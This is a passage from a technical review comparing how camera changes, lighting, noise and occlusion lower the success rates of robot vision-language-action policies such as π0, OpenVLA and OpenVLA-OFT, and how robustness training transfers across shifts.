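π0.5 is the only policy in both studies, and it lost 0.1 points in each. Even the strongest noise changed its first action no more than its own random sampling did, so the tested version may not use the readings at all. Its results agree, but they can't show whether noise is milder than zeroing.

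The two findings are compatible because some policies depend on arm readings and others hardly use them. Neither study tested whether ACT and the diffusion policies would tolerate 10 mm of noise.

A policy may also be able to locate its arm in two ways, from the camera images and from the arm readings. OpenVLA-OFT lost little performance when Shi and colleagues painted the robot out of the images, and none when Cui and colleagues scrambled the readings. Either source may be enough without the other. Neither test removed both at once, so the results don't show that OpenVLA-OFT can work without information about where its arm is.

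### Reading a robustness score

LIBERO-RIG shows how much a ranking can depend on the input that the test changes. The table gives success in percent for five of the policies, averaged over the five severities of each change:

| Policy | Inputs | No change | Scene camera moved | Wrist camera moved | Noisy hand pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Both cameras, arm readings | 96.9 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 96.8 |
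| OpenVLA-OFT | Both cameras, arm readings | 96.6 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 96.4 |
| X-VLA | Both cameras, arm readings | 97.6 | 29.5 | 82.3 | 92.7 |
| MolmoAct | Both cameras | 84.5 | 21.5 | 75.8 | 84.5 |
| NORA | Scene camera | 83.8 | 11.6 | 84.0 | 83.8 |

π0.5 has the highest score of the five when the scene camera moves and the lowest when the wrist camera moves. NORA goes from last to first, simply because it has no wrist camera.

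A robustness score means little unless readers know which camera views the test changed. For example, the score for the two-camera OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus should be reported as "59.7% with the scene camera moved and the wrist camera left in place" rather than "59.7% under camera changes".

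## Which shifts lower success most

A fair ranking of shifts keeps the policy, tasks and scoring the same and changes only the shift. Comparisons within one study come close to this, but scores from different papers also reflect differences in policy version and shift severity. In most of the within-study comparisons, geometric shifts lower success most, but in one study colour jitter does more harm than moving the image.

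### Camera changes in LIBERO-Plus

Before filtering their benchmark, Fei and colleagues ran ten policies on 2,000 variants of each kind of change. These are the success rates in percent for the four visual categories:

| Policy | No change | Camera | Sensor noise | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
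| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
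| Average drop in points | | 62 | 40 | 30 | 23 |

RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates actions as a sequence of compressed tokens. WorldVLA learns to predict the next camera image as well as actions. This UniVLA is a different model from the UniVLA in the LIBERO-Occ tests.

Of the four visual categories, camera changes lowered success most for all ten policies. Sensor noise caused the second-largest drop for seven policies, light for OpenVLA, and background texture for π0 and π0-FAST.

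Camera changes lowered success by 62 points on average, but the losses fell into two groups. Four policies, all with a wrist camera, lost between 19 and 40 points, and the other six lost at least 75. Five of the ten policies derive from OpenVLA, so the results are not independent. For comparison, starting the arm in a different pose, which is not a visual shift, lowered success by 60 points on average.

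The order of the shifts can also differ between task suites, so a ranking that holds on average can be wrong for a particular suite. On the final benchmark, π0-FAST scored 87% under camera changes and 37% under lighting changes on LIBERO-Spatial, but 33% and 92% on LIBERO-Long.

Later papers report scores on the filtered benchmark, so their results should be compared with the same ten policies' averages on the filtered variants, which are 26% for camera, 49% for noise, 67% for light and 72% for background. Filtering lowered the camera and noise averages, as expected, because it removed variants that most policies solved. The light and background averages instead rose by 6 and 4 points, probably because Fei and colleagues also rebalanced the types of change within each category.

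The gaps are smaller for newer policies, but the order is the same. The baseline policy in *JevVLA* (2026) scores 72.7% under camera changes, 81.6% under sensor noise, 85.6% under lighting changes and 88.9% with new backgrounds. The hardest and easiest categories are about 16 points apart, compared with 45 for the average of the ten earlier policies.

The largest camera changes, such as a 75° move around the scene, are far larger than an accidental knock would cause. The sensor noise category includes glass blur, which displaces pixels locally, so the category is not purely photometric.

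### Colour, masks and geometry in one test

Xie and colleagues test all three families, occlusion included, with the same policies and tasks. They report the scores of policies that they trained to be robust, along with the gain over the original policy. Subtracting the gain gives the original policy's score, here in percent:

| Shift | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |
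| Colour jitter | 66.5 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 47.5 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
| Structured occlusion | 55.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| Random occlusion | 35.8 | 94.5 | 87.3 |
| Image rotation | 43.5 | 95.3 | 82.3 |
| Image shift | 25.3 | 86.5 | 52.5 |
| Random crop | 5.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

Image shift moves the whole picture sideways, up or down. Random crop keeps only part of the picture and enlarges it to the original size.

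On average across the shifts in each family, geometric shifts lowered success most for all three policies, followed by masks and then photometric shifts. OpenVLA lost 46 points under geometric shifts, 26 under masks and 8 under photometric shifts. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 8, 3 and 2 points respectively. π0 lost 21 points under geometric shifts and 1 under masks, but its success rose by 1 point under photometric shifts.

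Geometric shifts clearly lower success most, but whether masks or photometric shifts rank second is uncertain except for OpenVLA. Every score is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests 400 episodes per condition. At success rates near 90%, the difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the small differences between masks and photometric shifts for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT could largely be due to chance.

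The masks also land at random, so these scores say little about scenes in which the target is really hidden.

Xie and colleagues ran every test at an "intermediate" severity, but they define severity differently for each family of shifts. For photometric shifts, it is the change in pixel values relative to the original image; for masks, the share of the image covered; and for geometric shifts, the movement as a share of a maximum. Intermediate shifts from different families may therefore not be equally severe.

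### Shifts that affect both cameras

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide another comparison in *RobustVLA*, which shares its name with the work by Guo and colleagues but is unrelated to it. They altered both the scene and the wrist view, so a policy could not fall back on an unchanged camera. These are the success rates in percent for three standard policies:

| Shift | Setting | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
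|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image shift | up to 30% of the image, towards the upper left | 25.4 | 40.2 | 31.2 |
| Image rotation | up to 30° anticlockwise | 41.6 | 75.1 | 49.5 |
| Colour jitter | maximum factor of 3 | 48.5 | 95.9 | 78.5 |
| Occlusion | one to three blocks with a maximum length of 20 | 75.5 | 95.2 | 88.3 |
| Erasing | noise blocks up to 0.1 of the image | 73.6 | 96.4 | 85.2 |

Image shift lowered success most for all ten policies in the study, including seven not in this table. The policies range from ones trained only on recordings to ones that learned further by trial and error in the simulator. Rotation had the second-largest effect on nine of them, but GEVRM, a policy designed to resist visual disturbances, did slightly worse under colour jitter than under rotation.

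The settings help explain the size of the gap. For the example camera used earlier, a 30% shift displaces a target 1 m away by about 25 cm. The occluding blocks, by contrast, are small. If their length is in pixels, three of the largest squares would cover less than 2% of the image.

Success under the same shift also varies widely between task suites, which the average doesn't show. Under image shift, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71% of episodes on LIBERO-Object but only 19% on LIBERO-Goal and 16% on LIBERO-Long. Under rotation, π0 succeeded in 69% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal but only 10% on LIBERO-Object, where it scored 92% under colour jitter.

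### When colour does more harm than geometry

Guo and colleagues found a different order. π0 scored 96.0% without any change, and the table lists the success rates in percent for π0 and OpenVLA from the most to the least harmful change for π0:

| Shift | Setting | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 10% of pixels at an extreme value | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 70 on a scale of 0 to 255 | 51.4 | 0.8 |
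| Colour jitter | maximum factor of 0.4 | 61.7 | 31.0 |
| Image rotation | up to 20° either way | 73.3 | 22.3 |
| Image shift | up to 15% of the image along each axis | 74.6 | 42.9 |
| Blur | Gaussian blur, standard deviation of 1 pixel | 93.7 | 59.3 |
| Simulated lighting | random intensity and direction | 94.3 | 64.4 |

Three photometric shifts lowered π0's success rate more than either geometric shift did, while two other photometric shifts barely lowered it. Photometric shifts therefore cannot be ranked as a group.

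The comparison tables in Xie and colleagues' paper list the same scores for untreated policies, to the decimal. These are most likely the same measurements, so they don't independently support this order. In Xie and colleagues' own tests, π0 scored 91.5% under colour jitter and 52.5% under image shift.

Results from *The Colosseum* (2024), an older benchmark that varies 14 properties of simulated scenes, also differ from those of LIBERO-Plus. The largest drops in success came from distracting objects, target colour and lighting, rather than from the camera. This may be because some of the tested policies combine images from several calibrated depth cameras into a 3D model, so they receive the camera pose that a standard VLA policy has to infer.

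### Severity, views and timing

The studies use the same names for quite different tests. Here are the results for three shifts, in percent:

| Shift and policy | Xie and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter, π0 | 91.5 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Colour jitter, OpenVLA | 66.5 | 31.0 | 48.5 |
| Image shift, π0 | 52.5 | 74.6 | 31.2 |
| Image shift, OpenVLA | 25.3 | 42.9 | 25.4 |
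| Image rotation, π0 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 49.5 |
| Image rotation, OpenVLA | 43.5 | 22.3 | 41.6 |

**Severity** probably accounts for much of the disagreement. With Gaussian noise at the intermediate severity of Xie and colleagues, π0 scored 91.8% and OpenVLA 65.5%. In Guo and colleagues' test, where the noise had a standard deviation of more than a quarter of the full brightness range, the two policies scored 51.4% and 0.8%. Guo and colleagues' blur was mild, however, with the same standard deviation as the weakest Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus and one-tenth that of the strongest.

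The published numbers don't always show how severe a shift is. Colour jitter with a factor of 0.4 usually means multiplying brightness by something between 0.6 and 1.4, and doing the same for the other properties. The exposure tests in RawVLA suggest that such a small change in brightness should hardly affect π0, yet π0 lost 34 points in the test with this factor. Zhang and colleagues used a nominal factor of 3 and found less harm. The two factors may be defined differently in the code, or the 34-point loss may come from another property, such as sharpness. Without example images, readers can't tell which test was more severe.

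Which camera views a test changes also affects the result. OpenVLA-OFT scored 86.5% under Xie and colleagues' image shift and 40.2% under Zhang and colleagues', which moved both camera images. If the first test left the wrist view unchanged, the policy could still have used it to find the object. However, neither Xie and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues specify which views they changed, and the severities also differ.

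The timing of the changes is harder to assess because the studies rarely report it. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether they redraw their image shift for every frame. If they do, the errors can partly cancel out, as with camera jitter. This might explain why their shift did less harm than Xie and colleagues' shift.

One part of Xie and colleagues' work gives some evidence on timing. They tested four types of pixel noise in an ordinary version and in a "dynamic" version that varies from frame to frame. OpenVLA did better with the dynamic version every time:

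| Noise | Ordinary version | Dynamic version |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| Uniform | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| Speckle | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 47.5 | 56.0 |

Average success is 61% with constant errors and 69% with rapidly changing ones, compared with 70% without noise. With 1,600 episodes per version, the 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is consistent with rapidly changing errors doing less harm, although the two versions may also differ in strength. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT lost so little in either version that their results don't help test this explanation.

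Timing may also explain why lighting hardly mattered in Guo and colleagues' simulation. They changed the direction of the light every three simulation steps, so any misleading shadow soon moved. In LIBERO-Plus, the lighting stays fixed throughout each episode, and π0 lost 15 points, compared with 2 in Guo and colleagues' simulation. But the tests differ in other ways too. For example, LIBERO-Plus also changes the colour of the light, which Guo and colleagues do not describe doing.

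### Comparisons without a common scale

Degrees of camera rotation, exposure values and the share of a target that is hidden have no common scale. Any of these shifts is harmless if it is small enough, and most can stop a policy from working if they are large enough, so their ranking depends on the sizes tested. For example, π0.5 succeeded 93% of the time after a 10° camera turn on LIBERO-RIG and 32% of the time at −6 EV in RawVLA's tests. Comparing those two results would make darkness look far worse than camera movement.

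The shift that lowers success most can be identified only for a stated range of severities. A useful range would be based on conditions where the robot will work, such as how far people tend to knock its camera and how dark the room gets. Benchmark designers mostly choose ranges that produce a good spread of scores, so their rankings apply to the benchmark's settings rather than to the risks in a particular workplace.

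Camera movement and real occlusion are especially hard to compare. With only a scene camera, OpenVLA-OFT lost 79 points under the camera changes of LIBERO-Plus and 48 points on LIBERO-Occ. The larger drop may not mean that moving the camera is worse, because the two studies used different trained versions of the policy and LIBERO-Occ leaves out the hardest cases, in which almost none of the target is visible.

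Xie and colleagues' test remains the most direct comparison of the three families, and Zhang and colleagues' results support its main finding. At commonly used settings, moving or turning the image tends to lower success more than mild colour changes or small random masks do. Neither study shows that moving or turning the image is worse than strong noise, very dark scenes or a real object in front of the target.

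### Two shifts at once

A robot moved to another room may face a new camera angle, different light and a new background at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested whether the combined effect of such changes is worse than their separate effects would suggest. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each single change and each pair of changes.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only one of the two changes, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each by their sum S gives the share of all successes that came from each condition, for example p₁₁ = s₁₁/S. The compositionality gap is

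Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The first bracket is the share of successes that occurred with the first change present, and the second bracket is the same for the second change. Because the four shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁·s₀₀ − s₁₀·s₀₁)/S²

The gap is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀·s₀₁/s₀₀, meaning the second change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the first is present. If the gap is negative, the second change removes a larger proportion when the first is present.

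For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time with a moved camera, 82.1% with changed light and 39.7% with both. If its success rate with no change is the 97.1% in the earlier table and the two effects are independent, the expected rate with both is 0.573 × 0.821/0.971 = 48.4%. Even a small gap of about −0.011 corresponds to a success rate almost 9 points below the expected one.

The next table makes the same comparison for all six visual pairs, in percent. It also includes the rate that would result if the losses in percentage points simply added up:

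| Changes | Same proportional loss | Losses add up | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and light | 72.5 | 70.8 | 67.1 |
| Background and noise | 63.1 | 60.2 | 51.1 |
| Light and noise | 60.5 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 46.0 | 37.7 |
| Light and camera | 48.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| Noise and camera | 42.2 | 31.7 | 36.7 |

All six measured rates are below the proportional prediction. In Fei and colleagues' significance test, all of these pairs except background and light have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. So do 12 of the full set of 15 pairs, which includes those that change the object layout or the arm's starting pose.

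Whether noise and camera changes make each other worse depends on the prediction used. Together they lowered success by more than the proportional prediction but by less than the sum of their separate losses. Background and camera changes more clearly make each other worse, because success with both changes was well below either prediction. A new background lowered success by only 11 points with the camera in its usual place, but by 20 points after the camera had moved. Testing each shift alone would therefore underrate the effect of background changes.

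These results come from one policy, and others may behave differently. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), which studies smaller policies without a large pretrained language model, reports that most pairs of changes did not compound. For example, a new table texture plus new distracting objects was no harder than the new texture alone.

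Zhang and colleagues combined a visual shift with a disturbance of the arm by rotating the images and adding random noise to the actions. π0 scored 49.5% with rotation, 77.5% with action noise and 45.9% with both, so adding noise to the rotation lowered its success by only about 4 points. OpenVLA scored 41.6% with rotation, 53.6% with action noise and 10.8% with both, a drop of about 31 points from rotation alone. If each disturbance had reduced OpenVLA's success by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the policy would have scored at least 22% with both.

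### Averages and searched worst cases

All the rankings so far average over random settings. A search for the worst setting can produce a different order. Suppose one shift lowers success to 70% at every setting, while another has no effect at 95% of settings and causes complete failure at the other 5%. The first is worse on average, but the second would rank as far more harmful in a search, because success falls to 0% at its worst settings.

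*Eva-VLA* (2025) describes a search for physical changes that make a policy fail. The method represents these changes as continuous numbers, such as the position and strength of a light, and repeatedly adjusts them. It needs only the trial results, not the network's internal calculations. The search covers lighting, printed patches placed in the scene, and changes in the position and orientation of objects. In the reported tests on OpenVLA models, every type of change produced a failure rate above 60%.

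A search shows how bad the lighting can get within the permitted limits, while a random test estimates how bad it usually is. The search result is therefore consistent with the small losses from random lighting in Guo and colleagues' simulation. Watanabe and colleagues found the same contrast with spotlights. A worst-case result is useful if someone might deliberately interfere with the robot, or if even a rare failure would be dangerous. Predicting everyday performance also requires knowing how often the bad settings occur.

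Like any other ranking of shifts, one based on a search for the worst settings depends on how far each shift is allowed to vary. Wider limits for lighting and narrower ones for the camera would make lighting more likely to rank as the worst shift. The ranking also depends on how long the search runs, because a search that stops early may miss the worst setting for a shift with many adjustable properties.

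### Does the order hold on real robots?

The few real-robot trials that compare shifts directly do not clearly reproduce the simulated order. Xie and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on an AIRBOT Play arm with two tasks, placing a cube on a plate and a carrot in a bowl. The perturbations were the same kinds of image change as in simulation. With ten trials per task, the untreated policy succeeded this often:

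| Condition | Cube | Carrot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8/10 | 10/10 | 18/20 |
| Colour jitter | 4/10 | 2/10 | 6/20 |
| Image rotation | 3/10 | 8/10 | 11/20 |
| Dynamic noise | 4/10 | 8/10 | 12/20 |

Colour jitter lowered success by 60 percentage points here but by only 2 in simulation. It also did more harm than rotation, with 6 successes in 20 trials compared with 11 in 20, although this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference comes entirely from the carrot task, since rotation did slightly more harm on the cube task.

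The real policy may have been more fragile because it learned from less data. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested π0 on a Fairino FR5 arm with an external camera and a wrist camera. In normal conditions, the policy succeeded every time, whether it had trained on 25, 50 or 100 demonstrations of picking up a bowl. Under disturbances, its success rate was 37.5% with 25 demonstrations, 60.0% with 50 and 65.0% with 100.

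Those trials can't rank visual shifts because Guo and colleagues grouped the disturbances into observation, environment, action and instruction, with ten trials per task for each group. The observation group mixes noise, colour jitter, blur and geometric shifts, and the environment group mixes changed lighting with irrelevant objects. The scores for picking up the bowl also include trials with faulty motor commands and misheard instructions.

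Their failure analysis suggests that real lighting can be much more harmful than their simulated version. A neon light changed the images severely, and in some trials with altered shadows the arm moved straight down towards the table. RawVLA's trials support this, since π0.5 never succeeded in low light with fixed camera processing. Real camera movement can also lower success sharply. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that π0's success rate fell from 63% to 16% after a 15° camera move. Because these results come from different robots and tasks, they don't show which shift matters more.

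Tests of older policies give better support for the simulated order. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap* compares several changes both in simulation and on a real arm, and reports a consistent order of difficulty. New camera positions were the hardest and new backgrounds the easiest, as in LIBERO-Plus. *The Colosseum* also includes matching real-world tests. Its simulated results explain about 61% of the variation in the real ones, so individual shifts could still rank differently in the real world.

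*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduces SIMPLER, which builds simulated copies of real test set-ups, matching the scene's appearance and the arm's response. The paper reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates. The LIBERO scenes have no such real counterpart, so this correlation doesn't validate a ranking from LIBERO.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to predict success rates without building a simulator. A generative model edits images from normal operation, for example to change the lighting. An anomaly detector then measures how unusual the edited images are for the policy and uses that measurement to predict the success rate. In more than 500 real trials under twelve altered conditions, the predicted and measured success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average.

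That is accurate enough to identify a shift likely to stop the robot from working, but not to rank shifts whose effects differ by only 10 points. Edited images also leave out the effects of the robot's own movements. If a bad prediction sends the arm to the wrong place, the next real image will show it there, but the recorded sequence continues as if the arm had moved correctly.

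## Whether training on one shift protects against others

If training on moved cameras also helps a policy in dim light, the two shifts probably cause failures through the same mechanism. Otherwise, the mechanisms probably differ. But a policy can't gain much under a shift it already tolerates, and a gain under a new shift may only mean that the policy got better at everything. Many published gains also come from testing on the same kinds of shift as in training, so they show what a policy can learn but not whether that training protects against other shifts.

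### OFT-Plus and the scene camera

The cleanest comparison comes from LIBERO-RIG, where Cui and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT alongside OFT-Plus. The two have the same architecture, but OFT-Plus had further training on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the five severities:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Scene camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
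| Scene camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Scene camera field of view | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Wrist camera moved | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Robot base moved | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Table height | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| Commands rotated | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Control rate | 66.1 | 65.3 |

The further training did not make the policy better at everything. Outside the three scene-camera rows, the policies differ by less than 2 points, and on the benchmark's remaining three axes they differ by at most 0.4.

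The gain for field of view is small in points because that change did less harm to begin with. It lowered the original policy's score by 9.2 points and OFT-Plus's by 4.8, so the further training removed about half of the loss. The training also removed about half of the loss from moving the camera and about 60% of the loss from turning it. LIBERO-Plus has no lens changes, but in some of its variants the camera is further away, which also shrinks everything in the image, so the field-of-view gain looks like real transfer between two geometric shifts.

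The gains did not carry over to moving the wrist camera, even though that is also a geometric shift. This helps rule out the explanation that OFT-Plus improved by learning to rely more on the wrist view. If it had, moving the wrist camera should have hurt it more than the original, but the difference was under a point.

In the test with rotated commands, the controller turns every movement by 2° to 25° about the vertical axis, as if someone had calibrated the camera and arm wrongly. This makes the policy's built-in rotation R wrong, just as moving the camera does. OFT-Plus probably learned to use the visible signs of a moved camera, which would not help here because no single image shows that the commands are rotated.

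Even for the scene camera, the protection is uneven. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus and tested it from another set of new viewpoints. It averaged 65.2%, against 50.3% for the original. It gained 57 points on LIBERO-Object and 36 on LIBERO-Long, but lost 23 on LIBERO-Spatial and 10 on LIBERO-Goal.

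### Training on the most harmful perturbation

Guo and colleagues train π0 to produce the recorded action from both the normal input and a perturbed one. π0 learns by predicting the direction that turns random noise into the recorded action, and its loss L(o) is the squared error of that prediction for the input o. For a perturbation ωᵢ, the extra loss is

rᵢ = L(ωᵢ(o)) − L(o)

To choose which perturbation to train on, Guo and colleagues use a method for multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At training step n, the method picks the perturbation with the highest value of

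rᵢ + α√(ln n / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of times it has picked perturbation i so far, and α, which they set to 1, controls how much it explores. The first term favours perturbations that currently do the most harm, and the second favours those it has rarely tried.

Suppose that after 100 steps the method has picked Gaussian noise 50 times and image rotation 5 times, with extra losses of 0.5 and 0.1 on its normalised scale. The method adds a bonus that is larger for shifts it has picked less often, so noise scores 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80 and rotation scores 0.1 + 0.96 = 1.06. It therefore picks rotation, although noise currently raises the loss more.

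The training loss is the sum of the ordinary loss, the loss on the chosen perturbation, and a term that trains the policy against small worst-case errors in the actions.

This rule suits perturbations that a policy can learn to overcome. Guo and colleagues' set doesn't include occlusion, and adding a mask that completely hides the target would be a mistake. The policy's loss under that mask would stay high because training can't restore the missing information, so the rule would keep selecting it.

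### Gains by type of shift

The table shows the full method's success rate in percent, followed by changes from untreated π0 in percentage points. "Random augmentation" picks perturbations at random, and "action noise only" leaves the input perturbations out of training:

| Shift | Full method: success | Full method: change | Without the bandit rule | Random augmentation | Action noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
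| Dead pixels | 93.8 | +73.0 | +57.7 | +33.7 | +20.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.8 | +42.4 | +32.9 | +12.7 | +4.3 |
| Image rotation | 94.4 | +21.1 | −2.6 | +12.6 | −9.2 |
| Image shift | 92.7 | +18.1 | −12.3 | −2.3 | −11.4 |
| Colour jitter | 69.5 | +7.8 | +0.6 | −7.7 | −7.8 |
| Blur | 95.5 | +1.8 | +1.5 | −5.0 | +0.4 |
| Simulated lighting | 95.6 | +1.3 | −1.9 | −5.3 | +0.3 |

The full method raised success above 90% under every shift except colour jitter, while success on normal images fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Training on random perturbations lowered success under four of the seven shifts. It also lowered success with irrelevant objects in the scene from 93.1% to 80.8%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to a few easy perturbations.

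Training and testing use the same kinds of image change, so most of these gains don't measure transfer. The version trained only on action noise is a better test of transfer. It did much better with dead pixels but worse with rotated, shifted or recoloured images. Guo and colleagues argue that training on action noise helps a policy correct the drift that bad images cause. That might explain the gain with dead pixels, but a general ability to correct drift should have helped with rotation too.

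Within the photometric family, the method also helped more against noise and dead pixels than against colour jitter. Noise and dead pixels corrupt pixels independently, so a network can learn to average over neighbouring ones, but averaging can't undo colour jitter because it changes the whole image consistently. The pattern was similar on OpenVLA, where the same method gained 60 points under Gaussian noise and 47 with dead pixels, but only 7 under colour jitter. Its gains there under rotation and image shift were only about 4 points each, far less than on π0.

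Training may still help against colour jitter. Xie and colleagues report 93.3% for their own version of π0 under colour jitter with the same nominal factor of 0.4, although the two papers' scores for untreated π0 differ widely, which suggests that their colour-jitter tests may not be equally strong. ChromaGuard's real-robot trials also show that training can make a policy tolerate large changes in brightness and saturation.

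In the real-robot trials with 100 demonstrations, Guo and colleagues' method raised success from 65.0% to 95.0%. Because these trials mixed disturbances, the results don't show which kinds of protection carried over from simulation.

### STRONG-VLA's two stages

Xie and colleagues argue that normal and perturbed images make conflicting demands. A policy needs to respond to fine detail in the first and ignore corrupted detail in the second. Their method, STRONG-VLA, therefore separates the two:

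1. In the first stage, the policy trains on perturbed recordings for 50,000 steps. It starts with altered instructions and then moves on to altered images. The images begin with noise and mild masks, followed by larger masks and limited shifts, and finally every perturbation at full strength. The share of perturbed examples rises as well.
2. In the second stage, the policy trains on normal recordings for 8,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate.

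Both stages use the same loss. The table gives the average gain over the original policy in percentage points:

| Family | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric | +1.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Masks | +5.3 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Geometric | +6.7 | +5.3 | +18.8 |
| Frame-varying noise, not in training | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.4 |

π0 recovered about 90% of what it had lost under geometric shifts, while OpenVLA recovered about 15%. Guo and colleagues' method showed the same contrast, so it probably reflects the policies more than the training method. One possible reason is that π0, unlike OpenVLA, could have learned to rely more on a wrist view, if the tests left that view unaltered.

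The test in the last row could hardly have shown strong transfer, because the held-out perturbations use the same types of noise as the training, redrawn for every frame, and the untreated policies already tolerated most of them. The near-zero gains are therefore weak evidence that generalisation to unseen visual changes is limited, as Xie and colleagues describe it.

OpenVLA had much room to improve only under salt-and-pepper noise, where its success rate rose by 6.0 points on both the version used in training and the held-out version. Equal gains would indicate complete transfer, but the same policy lost 6.3 points under held-out uniform noise. The standard error of such differences is roughly 3 points, so neither result is reliable on its own.

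A better test of transfer is to vary the severity of the same kind of noise. Gaussian noise at the strength Guo and colleagues tested reduced untreated OpenVLA's success rate to 0.8%. The version trained with STRONG-VLA scored only 1.0%, although its training included Gaussian noise and it scored 65.0% under Xie and colleagues' usual, milder setting. Guo and colleagues' version scored 60.9%, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the stronger noise in its training. STRONG-VLA's protection did carry over to the stronger noise for π0, raising success from 51.4% to 81.3%. Protection against mild noise therefore doesn't guarantee protection against stronger noise of the same kind.

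The ablations on OpenVLA cast doubt on the need for two stages, at least for images:

| Training | Trained visual shifts | Held-out visual shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| First stage only | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| Normal and perturbed data mixed | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Both stages | 51.3 | 68.6 |

The second stage clearly helps after the first. But mixing all the data from the start did almost as well, so splitting the training into stages added little.

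Xie and colleagues also measured whether normal and perturbed data push the network's weights in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and negative values mean opposed, untreated OpenVLA scored 0.09 for altered instructions and 0.51 for altered images. Training on normal images is therefore fairly compatible with training on altered ones. This may be why separating normal and perturbed data into two stages helped more with instructions, where success was 68.1% with two stages and 65.6% with mixed data.

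On the real AIRBOT arm, STRONG-VLA raised success under colour jitter from 6 to 12 out of 20 trials, and under rotation from 11 to 16. Success under frame-varying noise, the only visual shift not used in training, rose from 12 to 14, while success without perturbation fell from 18 to 16. Either of these two-trial differences could easily be due to chance.

### Training for new viewpoints

Other methods give the policy extra geometric information. In VIEWPACT, Tu and colleagues train a policy to estimate the positions and orientations of the target object and the robot's hand in the scene camera's coordinates, as well as to learn its usual actions. A simulator supplies the pose labels from many viewpoints. At run time, the policy receives only camera images.

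Estimating the poses of both the hand and the object raised the average success of the smaller policy, ACT, from 37.4% to 78.4% over five simulated tasks from unseen viewpoints. Estimating only the object's pose gave 55.2%, and estimating only the hand's pose gave 45.2%. This fits the idea that a policy can tolerate camera movement better if it measures the gap between the hand and the target, which requires knowing where both are.

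The policy gained far less under other shifts than under changes of viewpoint, even though the simulated training images also varied the objects, backgrounds and light. Success rose from 24% to 34% with new objects, from 14% to 25% in new scenes and from 40% to 53% with changed camera optics. With 20 episodes per task, each gain has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. Because the training images varied in these other ways, the gains cannot be attributed to viewpoint training alone.

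On a real two-armed robot, the method succeeded in 109 of 160 trials from unseen viewpoints, compared with 5 for the base policy. It used pose labels from both simulation and real recordings, and succeeded only 46 times with simulated labels alone and 45 times with real ones alone. With both, it succeeded in 79% of trials with smaller camera moves and 58% with larger ones.

In *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) supply the camera pose directly. They train an encoder on images from several cameras, together with each camera's position and angle. The encoder compresses these into a fixed number of tokens, and a second network must use the tokens to predict what a given camera sees. The wrist cameras provide extra viewpoints as they move. Han and colleagues then freeze the encoder and feed its tokens to π0.5 alongside the usual images.

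The table gives success in percent on 16 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, with four input views for both policies. The angles are how far the cameras moved around the workspace:

| Policy | Training position | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.9 | 43.4 | 34.1 | 30.1 |
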